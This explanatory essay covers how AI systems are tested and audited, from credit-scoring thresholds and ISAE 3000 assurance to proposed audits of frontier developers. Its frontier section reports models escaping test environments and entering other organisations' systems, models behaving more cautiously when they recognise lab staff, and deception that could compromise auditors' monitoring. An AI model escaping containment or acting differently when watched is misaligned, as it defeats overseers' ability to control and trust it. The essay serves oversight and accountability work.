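| Metric | The share of pairs, each with one repayer and one defaulter, in which the repayer gets the higher score | Horizontal standard defines it; credit profile selects it |
| Data | All loans the lender granted in one calendar year, none of them used in training, each followed for 12 months; three missed payments count as default | Credit profile |
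| Sample size | At least 5,000 loans, including at least 500 defaults | Credit profile |
| Threshold | The lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval, the margin of error around the result, must be at least 75 percent | Horizontal standard requires an interval; credit profile sets the value |
| Reporting rule | Report the result, its interval, the model version, every loan left out and why, and every earlier attempt at the test | Horizontal standard |

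Suppose the vendor's model ranks 77 percent of pairs correctly. Under the legal outcome, the vendor and a regulator could argue indefinitely about whether 77 percent is appropriate. Under the process clause, the model passes whether the vendor had written down a limit of 75 percent or 70 percent.

The model fails the test. It scored 77 percent, but with 500 defaults among 5,000 loans, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 74.5 percent. A model that scored 78 percent would pass. If the vendor had tested only 500 loans with 50 defaults, the margin would have been about 8 points, and the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 69 to 85 percent.

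The process clause does not clearly forbid a vendor from trying ten versions of the sample and reporting only the best one, but the test's reporting rule would require the vendor to disclose the other nine.

Writing out the test also shows what it misses. The lender knows who repaid only among the people it approved, so the test doesn't measure how well the model judged those it refused. An auditor can see this gap from the table, but not from the words "appropriate level of accuracy". Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards might require providers to state publicly which functions their evaluation covers and which interactions they have yet to test.

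### What counts as the same result

A laboratory normally reproduces a test by following the same steps and getting the same result. Many AI systems don't allow this, because the same model can give different outputs for the same input. Engineers can often force identical outputs by fixing the hardware, the software versions and the seed, which is the number that starts a program's random choices. But the lender's live system won't run under those conditions, so the result may not show how the system performs in use.

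Bisconti and Galisai therefore define reproducibility as "stability of measured properties under controlled variation". The outputs may differ between runs, as long as a measured property such as accuracy stays within stated limits when the tester deliberately changes the conditions. In practice, a test would go roughly like this:

1. The provider declares which parts of the system can vary, and supplies a software environment in which others can rerun the test.
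2. The laboratory fixes the seed and versions and takes a baseline measurement.
3. It changes the conditions in ways that reflect real use, and measures again.
4. It reports how much the results varied between runs and between hardware set-ups, with confidence intervals.
5. A second laboratory has reproduced the result if its own measurements fall within the declared limits.

A simple credit model hardly needs a limit on variation between runs, because after training it gives the same application the same score every time. Suppose the lender adds a language model that reads scanned bank statements and fills in each applicant's income. The system ranks 78 percent of pairs correctly at baseline. Over ten runs with different seeds, the figure ranges from 77.4 to 78.5 percent, and when the scans are blurred it falls to 76.6 percent. The system is stable if the credit profile allows runs to differ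 from the baseline by up to one point and results on poor scans to fall up to two points below it. A second laboratory that got 77.7 percent on other hardware would have reproduced the result, even if the language model read some applicants' incomes differently.

The definition of reproducibility is sensible, but whether a system meets it depends on which property the laboratory measures. Accuracy across all applicants could stay within one point even if one person in fifty was approved for a loan on Monday and refused on Tuesday with the same application. A credit profile would have to measure separately how often decisions change. It would also have to set the limit on variation, because a provider that can choose its own limit can make almost any system count as reproducible.

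### Are the methods ready?

Bisconti and Galisai concede that methods for evaluating AI are immature. Benchmarks often reward superficial pattern matching, and small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance. Bias and the potential for manipulation depend so much on context that testers need realistic scenarios, which are harder to specify than a single score. Pouget and Zuhdi compare most machine learning systems to the human body and ordinary software to an engine, which engineers can take apart and check piece by piece. They think this difference explains why so many AI standards cover governance and stay vague about technical detail.

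Reviews of published standards support the case for specifying test methods and thresholds. Pouget and Zuhdi cite an earlier JRC study that rated all eight of the promising AI standards it examined as middling or poor for maturity and level of detail. In *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, Schiff (2026) finds that ISO/IEC's technical reports on bias and on testing robustness raise expectations about performance but often do not set precise numerical thresholds.

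A bad test in a harmonised standard could be worse than no test, because a vendor that passed it would gain a presumption of conformity even if the regulator thought the test was poor. Under a general standard, the regulator can ask why the vendor did not use a better method.

This is a good reason to delay specifying some tests, but not all of them. Lenders have measured for decades how well credit scores rank borrowers, so a committee could specify that test now. A test for a language model that negotiates repayment plans with customers would be much harder to write. For such a model, a standard could specify how the provider reports its evidence and leave the choice of test open until researchers agree on one. ISO and IEC already publish "technical specifications", which can precede full standards in subjects where much is still uncertain. Where nobody knows a suitable threshold, Bisconti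 and Galisai propose that providers release a system to more users in stages and watch for early signs of harm.

### Training for the test

Once a standard publishes a test, developers can train for it. Schiff notes that standards that set performance targets can be open to gaming and hard to audit. For example, if a standard included a file of sample loans, a vendor could train its model on that file, and the model's excellent score would not show how well it handles other loans.

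The test in the table avoids this problem because only its method is public, not its data. The lender supplies recent loans whose outcomes nobody knew when the vendor trained the model, so the vendor can't have fitted the model to those outcomes.

A vendor could still neglect whatever the test doesn't measure. The ranking test measures only the order of the scores, so a model that doubled every borrower's predicted risk of default would do equally well. If the lender used those predictions to set interest rates, it would overcharge all its customers. A calibration test would catch this error, which is one reason to specify families of tests instead of a single number. Some training for the test is welcome, though, since a vendor that works to rank borrowers correctly is doing what the lender wants.

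For deliberate attacks and misuse, Bisconti and Galisai propose periodically updated libraries of simulated threats, as well as adversarial testing by people who are organisationally independent of the developers.

To refresh the tests, standards bodies would have to revise standards faster than they usually do. Pouget and Zuhdi say a standard usually takes about three years to develop and often more than five to update. Schiff suggests "living standards", which committees would update as the technology changes, and taskforces that could respond quickly to new problems.

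In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to repeal and replace the 2012 regulation on standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The plan is to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four, with clearer deadlines and wider use of interim outputs to support conformity (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*). Four years is still far too long for a list of attacks on language models. Setting a fixed review date for the sector profile, while leaving the slower horizontal standard alone, would help more. Even then, annual updates would be hard, because the Commission would still have to review and cite each new version before it carried a presumption of conformity.

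### Who decides what is tolerable?

Setting the threshold at 75 percent affects who can borrow. Repayment is harder to predict for people with short credit histories, such as recent immigrants and the young, so if a profile raised the threshold to 80 percent, lenders that specialise in these customers might have no model they could legally use. At 70 percent, lenders would make more loans that people can't repay and refuse more good applicants. Measuring the model can't show which of these errors matters more.

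According to Pouget and Zuhdi, standard setters at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked both the expertise and the authority. ANEC, the consumer body, and European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, argued that such decisions must "remain within the remit of the democratic process".

They also work largely in private. Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the participating bodies, and participants who use information that isn't in the official minutes may not reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is meant to open up the committee's work, warns that all ongoing projects are subject to confidentiality requirements.

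#### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group said a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, release minutes and working documents, and apply rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September.

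In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission defended the existing division of work. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and responsible for the technical content of their standards, while seven Commission officials follow the AI committee as observers, without voting rights. The Commission gave three main reasons for rejecting the complainant's demands:

- **Legal status.** In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission holds that this applies only after it has cited a standard, so the ruling doesn't cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests.
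- **Expertise.** The rules for expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applied to the AI committee, this would exclude the companies that build AI systems and know most about them.
- **Existing safeguards.** Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and the European Parliament or a member state can object formally to a standard once the Commission has cited it.

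The Commission responded to the claim that industry dominates the committee by citing a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is weak evidence, because the Commission holds no official statistics and the committee's membership list doesn't show professional affiliations. The "independents" may also include consultants, and the complainant wanted to know who consultants' clients were.

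Anjinho was not satisfied with the level of transparency. In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court had taken no position on access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness.

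The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. But she stressed that procedures for designing measures so important to EU law should be transparent. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. She announced this request on 27 November.

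The safeguards she accepted work better for methods than for thresholds. The Commission checks whether a standard is consistent with the law, but maintains that it has no power to interfere in technical content beyond that. If the law requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, thresholds of 70 and 80 percent might both be consistent with it, and the committee would still choose between them. The public enquiry would let outsiders object to the chosen threshold, but they would not see which alternatives the committee had rejected or whose experts had argued for them.

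#### Thresholds set in public

Pouget and Zuhdi proposed that the Commission itself set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights, working with representatives of civil society, in guidelines or common specifications. In their example, a consistent 20 percent disparity between protected groups in the scores from a job evaluation system would trigger further investigation. The figure might be much lower for a system that controls access to medical services.

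This fits the layered scheme. A committee of engineers and statisticians could specify how to measure accuracy, how many loans to test and what to report, and a public authority could decide what result is good enough for consumer credit and explain why. Companies would still lobby over the threshold, but the authority would have to answer for it, and borrowers would know who had set it.

The Commission told Anjinho in February that it was not planning common specifications for the AI Act at that stage. It said it might issue guidance to fill gaps left by late standards, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Its October proposal would clarify when it can use common specifications, but they would remain a back-up for when full standards aren't ready.

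## The case for using the audit profession's existing rules

If a public authority set a threshold for credit models, the lender could test its model and announce a pass, but the investors would still have only the lender's word. They would want someone independent to check, and that person would need rules on who counts as independent, how much evidence to gather and how to word the conclusion. Some auditors argue that these rules already exist and that only the criteria for AI are missing.

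Shea Brown of BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, makes this case most fully in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026). Brown warns that rebuilding assurance from scratch would waste time and produce weaker rules than accountants already have. Practitioners at the large accounting firms make similar arguments. Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* applies a KPMG audit approach to an invented credit-scoring system and argues that auditors needn't wait for AI standards. ACCA and EY's *AI assessments* also suggests using the profession's general standard.

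The advocates of this approach sell the kind of services they recommend. BABL AI sells audits and certifies auditors, and Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* describes how EY has been extending its assurance services to AI. If AI assurance had to follow the accountants' standards, firms that already follow them would have a head start.

### How ISAE 3000 works

The main set of rules is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Auditors use it for subjects such as sustainability reports and companies' compliance with the law.

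#### Five roles

ISAE 3000 adds two roles, the measurer and the engaging party, to the three parties that ICAEW requires. One organisation can fill several of the five roles.

| Role | What it involves | In the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible party | Answers for the thing under examination | The lender, which makes the loan decisions |
| Measurer or evaluator | Measures that thing against the criteria | The lender's analysts, or a testing firm |
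| Engaging party | Hires the practitioner | The lender, though the investors or a regulator could do it instead |
| Practitioner | Gathers evidence and gives a conclusion | An independent audit firm |
| Intended users | Rely on the report | The investors |

The vendor trained the model but has no role here. This works if the engagement covers the lender's past decisions, because the lender holds the records of those decisions. A claim about the training data would depend on the vendor's records, and an auditor who didn't expect to see them would normally have to refuse the engagement.

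#### The subject matter

The auditor next needs to know what the lender is claiming. The underlying subject matter might be all the loan decisions from January to June. The lender measures these and makes a statement, such as "our approval rates for men and women differed by 4.6 percentage points, which is within our limit of five". The auditor then concludes whether that statement is right.

This can mislead investors. If the lender had correctly measured and reported a gap of 20 points without mentioning a limit, the auditor could give a clean opinion. The opinion would mean that the lender had measured the gap honestly, not that the model was fair.

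#### Five tests of suitable criteria

An auditor can't accept the engagement unless the criteria are suitable. "Fair" on its own fails, because IAASB rules out vague descriptions of expectations. A limit of five points on the gap in approval rates is much better, but it still has to pass five tests:

- **Relevance.** The result must help the intended users make decisions. Investors who worry about discrimination claims could use it.
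- **Completeness.** The criteria must not leave out anything likely to affect those decisions. This one might fail, because the lender could approve men and women at similar rates but charge women more interest.
- **Reliability.** Different auditors must be able to measure the same thing reasonably consistently. They would need to know, for example, whether an application that the customer withdrew counts as a refusal.
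- **Neutrality.** The criteria must not bias the result. A lender that already knew its gap was 4.6 points could have chosen a limit of five to make sure it passed.
- **Understandability.** The users must be able to understand the result. "Approval rates for men and women" would be clearer to most investors than "statistical parity difference", the technical name for the same comparison.

If only part of a claim has suitable criteria, the auditor can examine that part alone. The lender could leave out "resilient" and get an opinion only on its approval rates, and the auditor might need to disclose the omission in the report. The auditor should also consider whether the lender has left out more important matters with worse results.

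#### Established and specially developed criteria

Auditors may presume that criteria are suitable if they are relevant to the users and come from the law or from a recognised body of experts that follows a transparent due process. The IAASB calls these established criteria. A published credit profile with a limit on the approval gap would probably qualify, although the complaints about secrecy on the European AI committee show that people can disagree about what counts as transparent.

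Without such a profile, the lender has to develop criteria for its own engagement, and the auditor has to do more work to judge whether they are suitable. Ideally, the investors would confirm that a limit of five points suits their purposes. According to Brown, most criteria for AI are still developed for a single engagement, so individual auditors have to make decisions that standards bodies have already made for financial accounts.

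#### Reasonable and limited assurance

For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "the lender's statement is correct in all material respects". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material misstatement.

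An auditor giving reasonable assurance might recalculate the gap from every application and test the controls that stop staff from deleting records. For limited assurance, the auditor might look at quarterly totals and ask staff about anything odd. Both levels require equally good criteria, and the size of error that matters is the same. An auditor who fails to find enough evidence for reasonable assurance can't switch to limited assurance for that reason.

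#### Attestation and direct engagements

In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor measures the subject matter against the criteria and the auditor gives a conclusion on the result, whereas in a direct engagement the auditor also does the measuring. The IAASB wrote ISAE 3000's requirements for attestation, though auditors can adapt them for direct engagements. Attestation may suit AI better for now, because machine-learning specialists can run the tests while auditors examine how they did it.

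### An auditor's plan for a credit model

Compact uses an invented credit-scoring system to show how auditors might put this into practice. For each of three criteria, the auditor checks the controls and also tests more directly.

| Criterion | Check of controls | More direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Did the company have fairness policies when it developed the model? | Compare approval rates across groups, such as men and women |
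| Reliability | Does it keep up-to-date logs of errors and drift? | Rerun past applications and confirm that the scores and decisions are the same |
| Security | Has it set up access controls and encryption? | Inspect five to ten data operations to see whether the encryption works |

The plan is sensible, and an auditor could start on it immediately, but its fairness test sets no limit on the gap in approval rates. An auditor who found a gap of five points would still have to decide whether that was too much. Compact accepts that criteria tailored to each system could make audits inconsistent, and recommends drawing on recognised frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's, but neither of these sets a limit for approval rates.

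The plan also doesn't fully fit ISAE 3000. Compact suggests that reports separate procedures that support reasonable assurance, such as direct tests, from those that support limited assurance, such as reviews of controls. Under ISAE 3000, the level of assurance applies to the conclusion as a whole, and reasonable assurance can require tests of controls. Even auditors who favour the existing rules don't yet agree on how to apply them to AI.

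### The Digital Services Act audits

Brown's main evidence that the rules work is that the EU has already applied them to algorithms. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company met its duties under the Act, including its duty to assess and reduce the systemic risks its service creates. The auditor then gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative".

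The European Commission explicitly based its audit method on ISAE 3000, according to Brown. It required reasonable assurance and referred to ISQM 1, the profession's standard for managing quality inside audit firms. BABL AI was among those who lobbied for this.

According to Brown, the framework worked in the early audits. The division of roles made sense, and practitioners understood what they had to report. Most of the requirements were procedural. Auditors had to check, for example, whether a platform had a risk management process, documented its systems and followed its own policies, which the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) were able to do.

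The auditors struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved because few suitable criteria existed. They had to derive criteria from the law, and each firm added its own tests of what was sufficient. Brown concludes that the profession's existing rules were ready to use, but the criteria for judging algorithms still had to be developed.

Brown is not a neutral source, because he campaigned for this approach, and he does not say how many platforms passed or which duties they failed. ACCA and EY have a similar commercial interest, but they describe these audits as covering governance and control processes. If that is right, the audits are weak evidence that ISAE 3000 works for assessing how AI systems behave, because they mostly applied it to work accountants already knew how to do.

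And because each firm developed its own criteria, two platforms could both have received positive opinions after facing quite different tests.

#### Are criteria all that is missing?

Brown points out that auditors have extended their methods before, to environmental reports, cyber security and sustainability. Brown describes the criteria for sustainability reports as mature and widely accepted, but Kenya's accountancy body, ICPAK, reports in its *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025) that a lack of specific guidance for auditors still led to inconsistent assurance and made reports harder to compare. Sustainability is therefore an awkward example for the case for existing rules, since the IAASB responded with ISSA 5000, a separate standard for sustainability assurance.

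This suggests that the profession can adapt, but that AI may need new rules for auditors as well as criteria. According to ACCA and EY, Germany's Institute of Public Auditors already has a standard for voluntary audits of AI systems, IDW PS 861, last updated in March 2023. It includes criteria on ethics, law, traceability, IT security and performance, and the auditor examines the company's description of its system.

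### Systems whose outputs vary

Brown accepts that ISAE 3000 leaves other questions open. Accountants developed its concepts for fairly fixed subjects, such as a set of accounts, but many AI systems' outputs vary.

#### How many outputs are enough?

The basic credit model is easy to audit in this respect because its scores don't vary and the lender records every decision. An auditor can recalculate the approval gap without taking a sample.

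The language model that reads scanned bank statements is harder. Suppose the lender claims that it misreads an applicant's income on fewer than 1 percent of statements. The auditor picks statements at random and checks the model's figure against each one. The number needed depends on the limit, on how confident the auditor wants to be, and on how many errors turn up:

| Claimed error rate | Confidence | Errors found | Statements needed |
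|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 percent | 95 percent | 0 | 299 |
| Below 1 percent | 95 percent | 1 | 473 |
| Below 1 percent | 99 percent | 0 | 459 |
| Below 0.1 percent | 95 percent | 0 | About 3,000 |

The arithmetic is standard, but ISAE 3000 doesn't specify which row an auditor should use. The IAASB treats the level of assurance as a matter of professional judgement that auditors can't ordinarily express as a number. One auditor might therefore stop after 299 statements and another after 459, and both could call the result reasonable assurance.

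They might also count differently. An auditor who ran 30 statements through the model ten times each would have 300 readings. These would show how much the model's readings of the same statement vary, but 30 statements are far too few to show whether it misreads 1 percent of statements. And if all the scans were clear, even 3,000 statements would show little about how well the model reads blurred ones.

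The standard does help with results close to the limit. In one of IAASB's examples, the criteria permit an error rate of 10 percent and the auditor finds 9 percent. The auditor may then need to do more work, even for limited assurance. The same caution would apply if the income reader made nine errors in 1,000 statements. The observed rate is below 1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.7 percent.

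#### What counts as a material misstatement?

A misstatement is a difference between what the lender reports and what it would have reported had it measured properly. It is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the intended users' decisions. If the lender reports a gap of 4.6 points and the auditor calculates 4.8, the investors probably won't care, but they probably will if the auditor calculates 5.2, because that exceeds the lender's own limit.

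When a system's behavior varies between runs, there may be no single correct description of it. Suppose the lender runs the same applications through its system twice and finds a gap of 4.6 points in one run and 5.1 in the other. It isn't clear whether reporting 4.6 would be a misstatement. Better criteria could settle this by limiting variation between runs, as Bisconti and Galisai propose, so Brown is partly right that what's missing is criteria.

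Better criteria wouldn't settle whose decisions an auditor should consider when judging whether a fault is material. Suppose a fault makes the lender refuse 40 people who should have qualified. That matters a great deal to those 40, but perhaps not to someone deciding whether to fund the lender. The IAASB lists the number of people affected among the factors an auditor may consider, but materiality still depends on what the report's users need to know. An audit for a regulator or a consumer group might treat the same fault as material.

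### Combining audit and machine-learning skills

Under ISAE 3000, the partner in charge must have extensive training and practice in assurance, and must know enough about the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. The partner can use an outside expert, but must check that the expert is competent and objective, have a sufficient understanding of the expert's field, and judge whether the work is adequate. The partner remains solely responsible for the conclusion.

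This could easily go wrong with AI. A partner who didn't understand why 300 readings of 30 statements are different from 300 statements could not judge the expert's sample. In Brown's view, the firms best placed to test AI systems often lack deep training in assurance, and firms with that training often lack the technical skills.

Richard Jackson of EY, quoted in the Journal of Accountancy, wants auditors and IT professionals to assess the risks together, which he calls a "two-in-the-box mentality". Compact leaves open whether IT auditors can do the work alone or need data scientists and lawyers. Pairing auditors with IT professionals seems adequate for the credit model, which has well-established tests. It offers less protection where technical experts disagree about how to test a system.

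The shortage of skills may also affect what auditors offer. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, told the Journal of Accountancy that she thinks audits of how a system functions are more likely at companies that develop AI, while audits of companies that use it may focus on governance. If so, the lender might get an opinion on its governance even though its investors wanted one on the model.

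### A new profession or licensed verifiers?

Others think AI auditing needs its own profession, or verifiers licensed by the state. They can argue that technical skill is central to the work and that accountants therefore shouldn't control entry to it. Brown quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, as wanting a professional field that is "plural rather than in the hands of a few consultancies".

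ISAE 3000 is less exclusive than this criticism implies. Practitioners need not be accountants if they follow ethical and quality rules at least as demanding as the accountants' own. These rules cover conflicts of interest, such as selling other services to an assurance client. A machine-learning firm could adopt them, but if no regulator or professional body oversees the firm, it isn't obvious who would discipline it for breaking them.

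Accountancy's record is mixed. Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, uses the collapse to show that auditors put their reputations at stake. The case also shows that an established auditor can approve misleading accounts, and that the penalty may come too late for investors.

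#### The UK's roadmap

The British government planned to encourage a new profession. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent assurance firms made up a relatively small part of that market. The roadmap estimated that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to adopting AI.

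The plan included an £11 million innovation fund and a consortium to lay the foundations for the profession, including a code of ethics and a skills framework. Brown welcomes this work but wants it to use the vocabulary of ISAE 3000.

The roadmap's future is uncertain. The government's website now labels it as first published under the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government", but the label does not show whether that government's successor has kept the plan.

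#### Virginia's study

A bill put to the Virginia General Assembly (2026) defined an independent verification organisation as a person or entity licensed by the state's IT agency to assess AI. The version legislators passed, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), only ordered a study of whether to create a framework for these organisations.

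The final votes were 84 to 14 and 40 to 0, according to Fathom (2026), which supports the idea. The study had to consider, among other things:

- how large the risks from AI in Virginia are;
- whether measurable metrics exist for those risks;
- which standards already apply, and how people evaluate whether they work;
- what other states do, and what a framework would cost.

If the commission (JCOTS) recommended a framework, it also had to consider whether licensing was feasible and whether the IT agency or another state body could run it. Its report was due on 1 November 2026, three days before the commission's last scheduled meeting of the year.

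Virginia's IT agency may not be ready for the job. In October, a state watchdog found that the agency was falling short in its oversight of AI, with unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risk (Mirshahi, 2026, *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*). These problems would make it hard for the agency to judge whether a verifier assesses risk properly.

Brown argues that ISAE 3000 already answers the study's questions almost one for one. The standard covers how a verifier should gather evidence and report, but it doesn't estimate the risks in Virginia or the cost of a state scheme, and it doesn't give anyone the power to withdraw a bad verifier's licence. California has gone further towards controlling who may do the work. According to the Transparency Coalition, its legislators created a registry of AI auditors and barred anyone not on it from offering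 or conducting an AI audit.

A state could combine the two approaches by licensing verifiers and requiring them to follow ISAE 3000 or an equally strict standard. In Virginia, though, even that might not help the lender's investors, because the Act concerns standards for preventing personal injury and property damage, and unfairly refusing a loan causes neither.

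## The case for auditing frontier developers as well as their models

Suppose the language model that reads bank statements for the lender comes from a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The lender's auditor could test how accurately the model reads incomes, but those tests wouldn't show whether the developer protects the model from theft, or whether managers overruled the safety staff to release it on time.

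*Frontier AI Auditing*, led by Miles Brundage of the research institute AVERI, argues for auditing the developer too. Brundage's group thinks an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model can be fully credible only if someone has also audited that model. The group includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI models, so some of its members would gain from more demand for this work.

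### What tests of a released product miss

Some failures happen before a model reaches any customer, so a customer who tests the finished product would not learn about them. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from a test environment and then entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

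Brundage's group uses the term "abstraction error" for treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. An auditor could make this mistake in four ways:

- The auditor examines the public chatbot, while the company's own engineers use a version with wider permissions.
- The company gives the same model a new tool or loosens a filter, so the product becomes riskier than the one the auditor tested.
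- Each part passes its own test, but the parts are dangerous together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single chat might still help with it as a chain of smaller steps.
- The company protects its public service well but its model weights badly. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's filters.

Internal use and theft of models are good reasons to audit the company, because tests of the product would reveal neither. New tools and looser filters are weaker reasons, because an auditor could account for them by testing the whole product instead of the model alone, and retesting it after changes.

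Inside access can also reveal how a company's research is changing. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, a private version of its August risk report and a large amount of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

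METR published a broader study alongside the review. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, summarised it in a letter to a House of Commons committee. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI to do research. Testing Claude couldn't have shown a customer how much of Anthropic's research it was doing.

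Tests can also mislead if models behave differently depending on who is asking. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and changed only the identity it presented to the model. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI lab employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, while newer ones do not. Auditing the developer would let an auditor compare test results with incident reports, but it wouldn't solve this problem.

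### What a frontier audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines its subject as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both are based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". For example, an auditor can use records to verify how much computing power a developer says it used to train a model. To evaluate whether the developer protected that model well enough, the auditor also needs a standard for adequate protection.

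A model counts as frontier if its general performance is no more than a year behind the best. The proposal focuses on models whose weights are not public and on the companies that train them or significantly extend their abilities, so it wouldn't cover the lender.

The proposal covers four kinds of risk: people misusing a model, a model behaving in ways its developer didn't intend, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It excludes slower changes, such as people losing skills because they leave the work to AI. Brundage's group checked the four categories against the 300 latest entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that they covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. This is reassuring about publicly visible harms, but such a database will tend to miss what happens inside companies, which is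 the proposal's main concern.

Auditors would examine the company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and how its people make safety decisions. Hardware matters partly because unexplained computing may point to a model the auditor doesn't know about.

At a minimum, auditors would be able to query a model far more freely than ordinary customers. To reach stronger conclusions, they might need the weights, versions of the model without safeguards, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and interviews with staff. The developer shouldn't watch the tests, or train on the auditor's questions without consent. If the developer refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

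### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor who has to take more on trust can conclude less. Brundage's group therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column gives the group's view in January 2026 of when each level would be ready.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Abilities that only sophisticated prompting brings out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Achievable now |
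| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inside of key systems, decision records, interviews | The company's own capability tests gave the same results when the auditor repeated them, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring | Computing records show no hidden training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
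| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

Suppose a developer claims to do a safety review before every large training run. At AAL-1, the auditor reads the policy and asks key staff about it. At AAL-2, the auditor picks several past runs, looks for their reviews, and asks people in different departments how they made the decisions in practice. At AAL-3, the auditor can compare the reviews with accounts of all the computing the company used, so a large run without a review should stand out. At AAL-4, several independent teams also check that nobody has tampered with the hardware or the records.

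The top level borrows from arms control. Brundage's group thinks this level might one day help verify cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety.

At the lowest level, AAL-1, the name "limited assurance" could mislead investors who know the term from accountancy. The group accepts that AAL-1 wouldn't qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards, because the auditor relies so heavily on what the company says. The group's very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

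In January, the group considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. It recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At least one company now provides access of the AAL-2 kind or deeper. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". But METR's two November reports concern AI research at Anthropic, so they aren't an audit of the whole company.

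### What developers have agreed to do

#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models has both insiders and outsiders work on managing systemic risk, meaning risk on a scale that could affect society as a whole. Under its eighth commitment, providers must assign responsibility for overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for assigning the responsibilities, which was the part of the commitment that most needed clarification.

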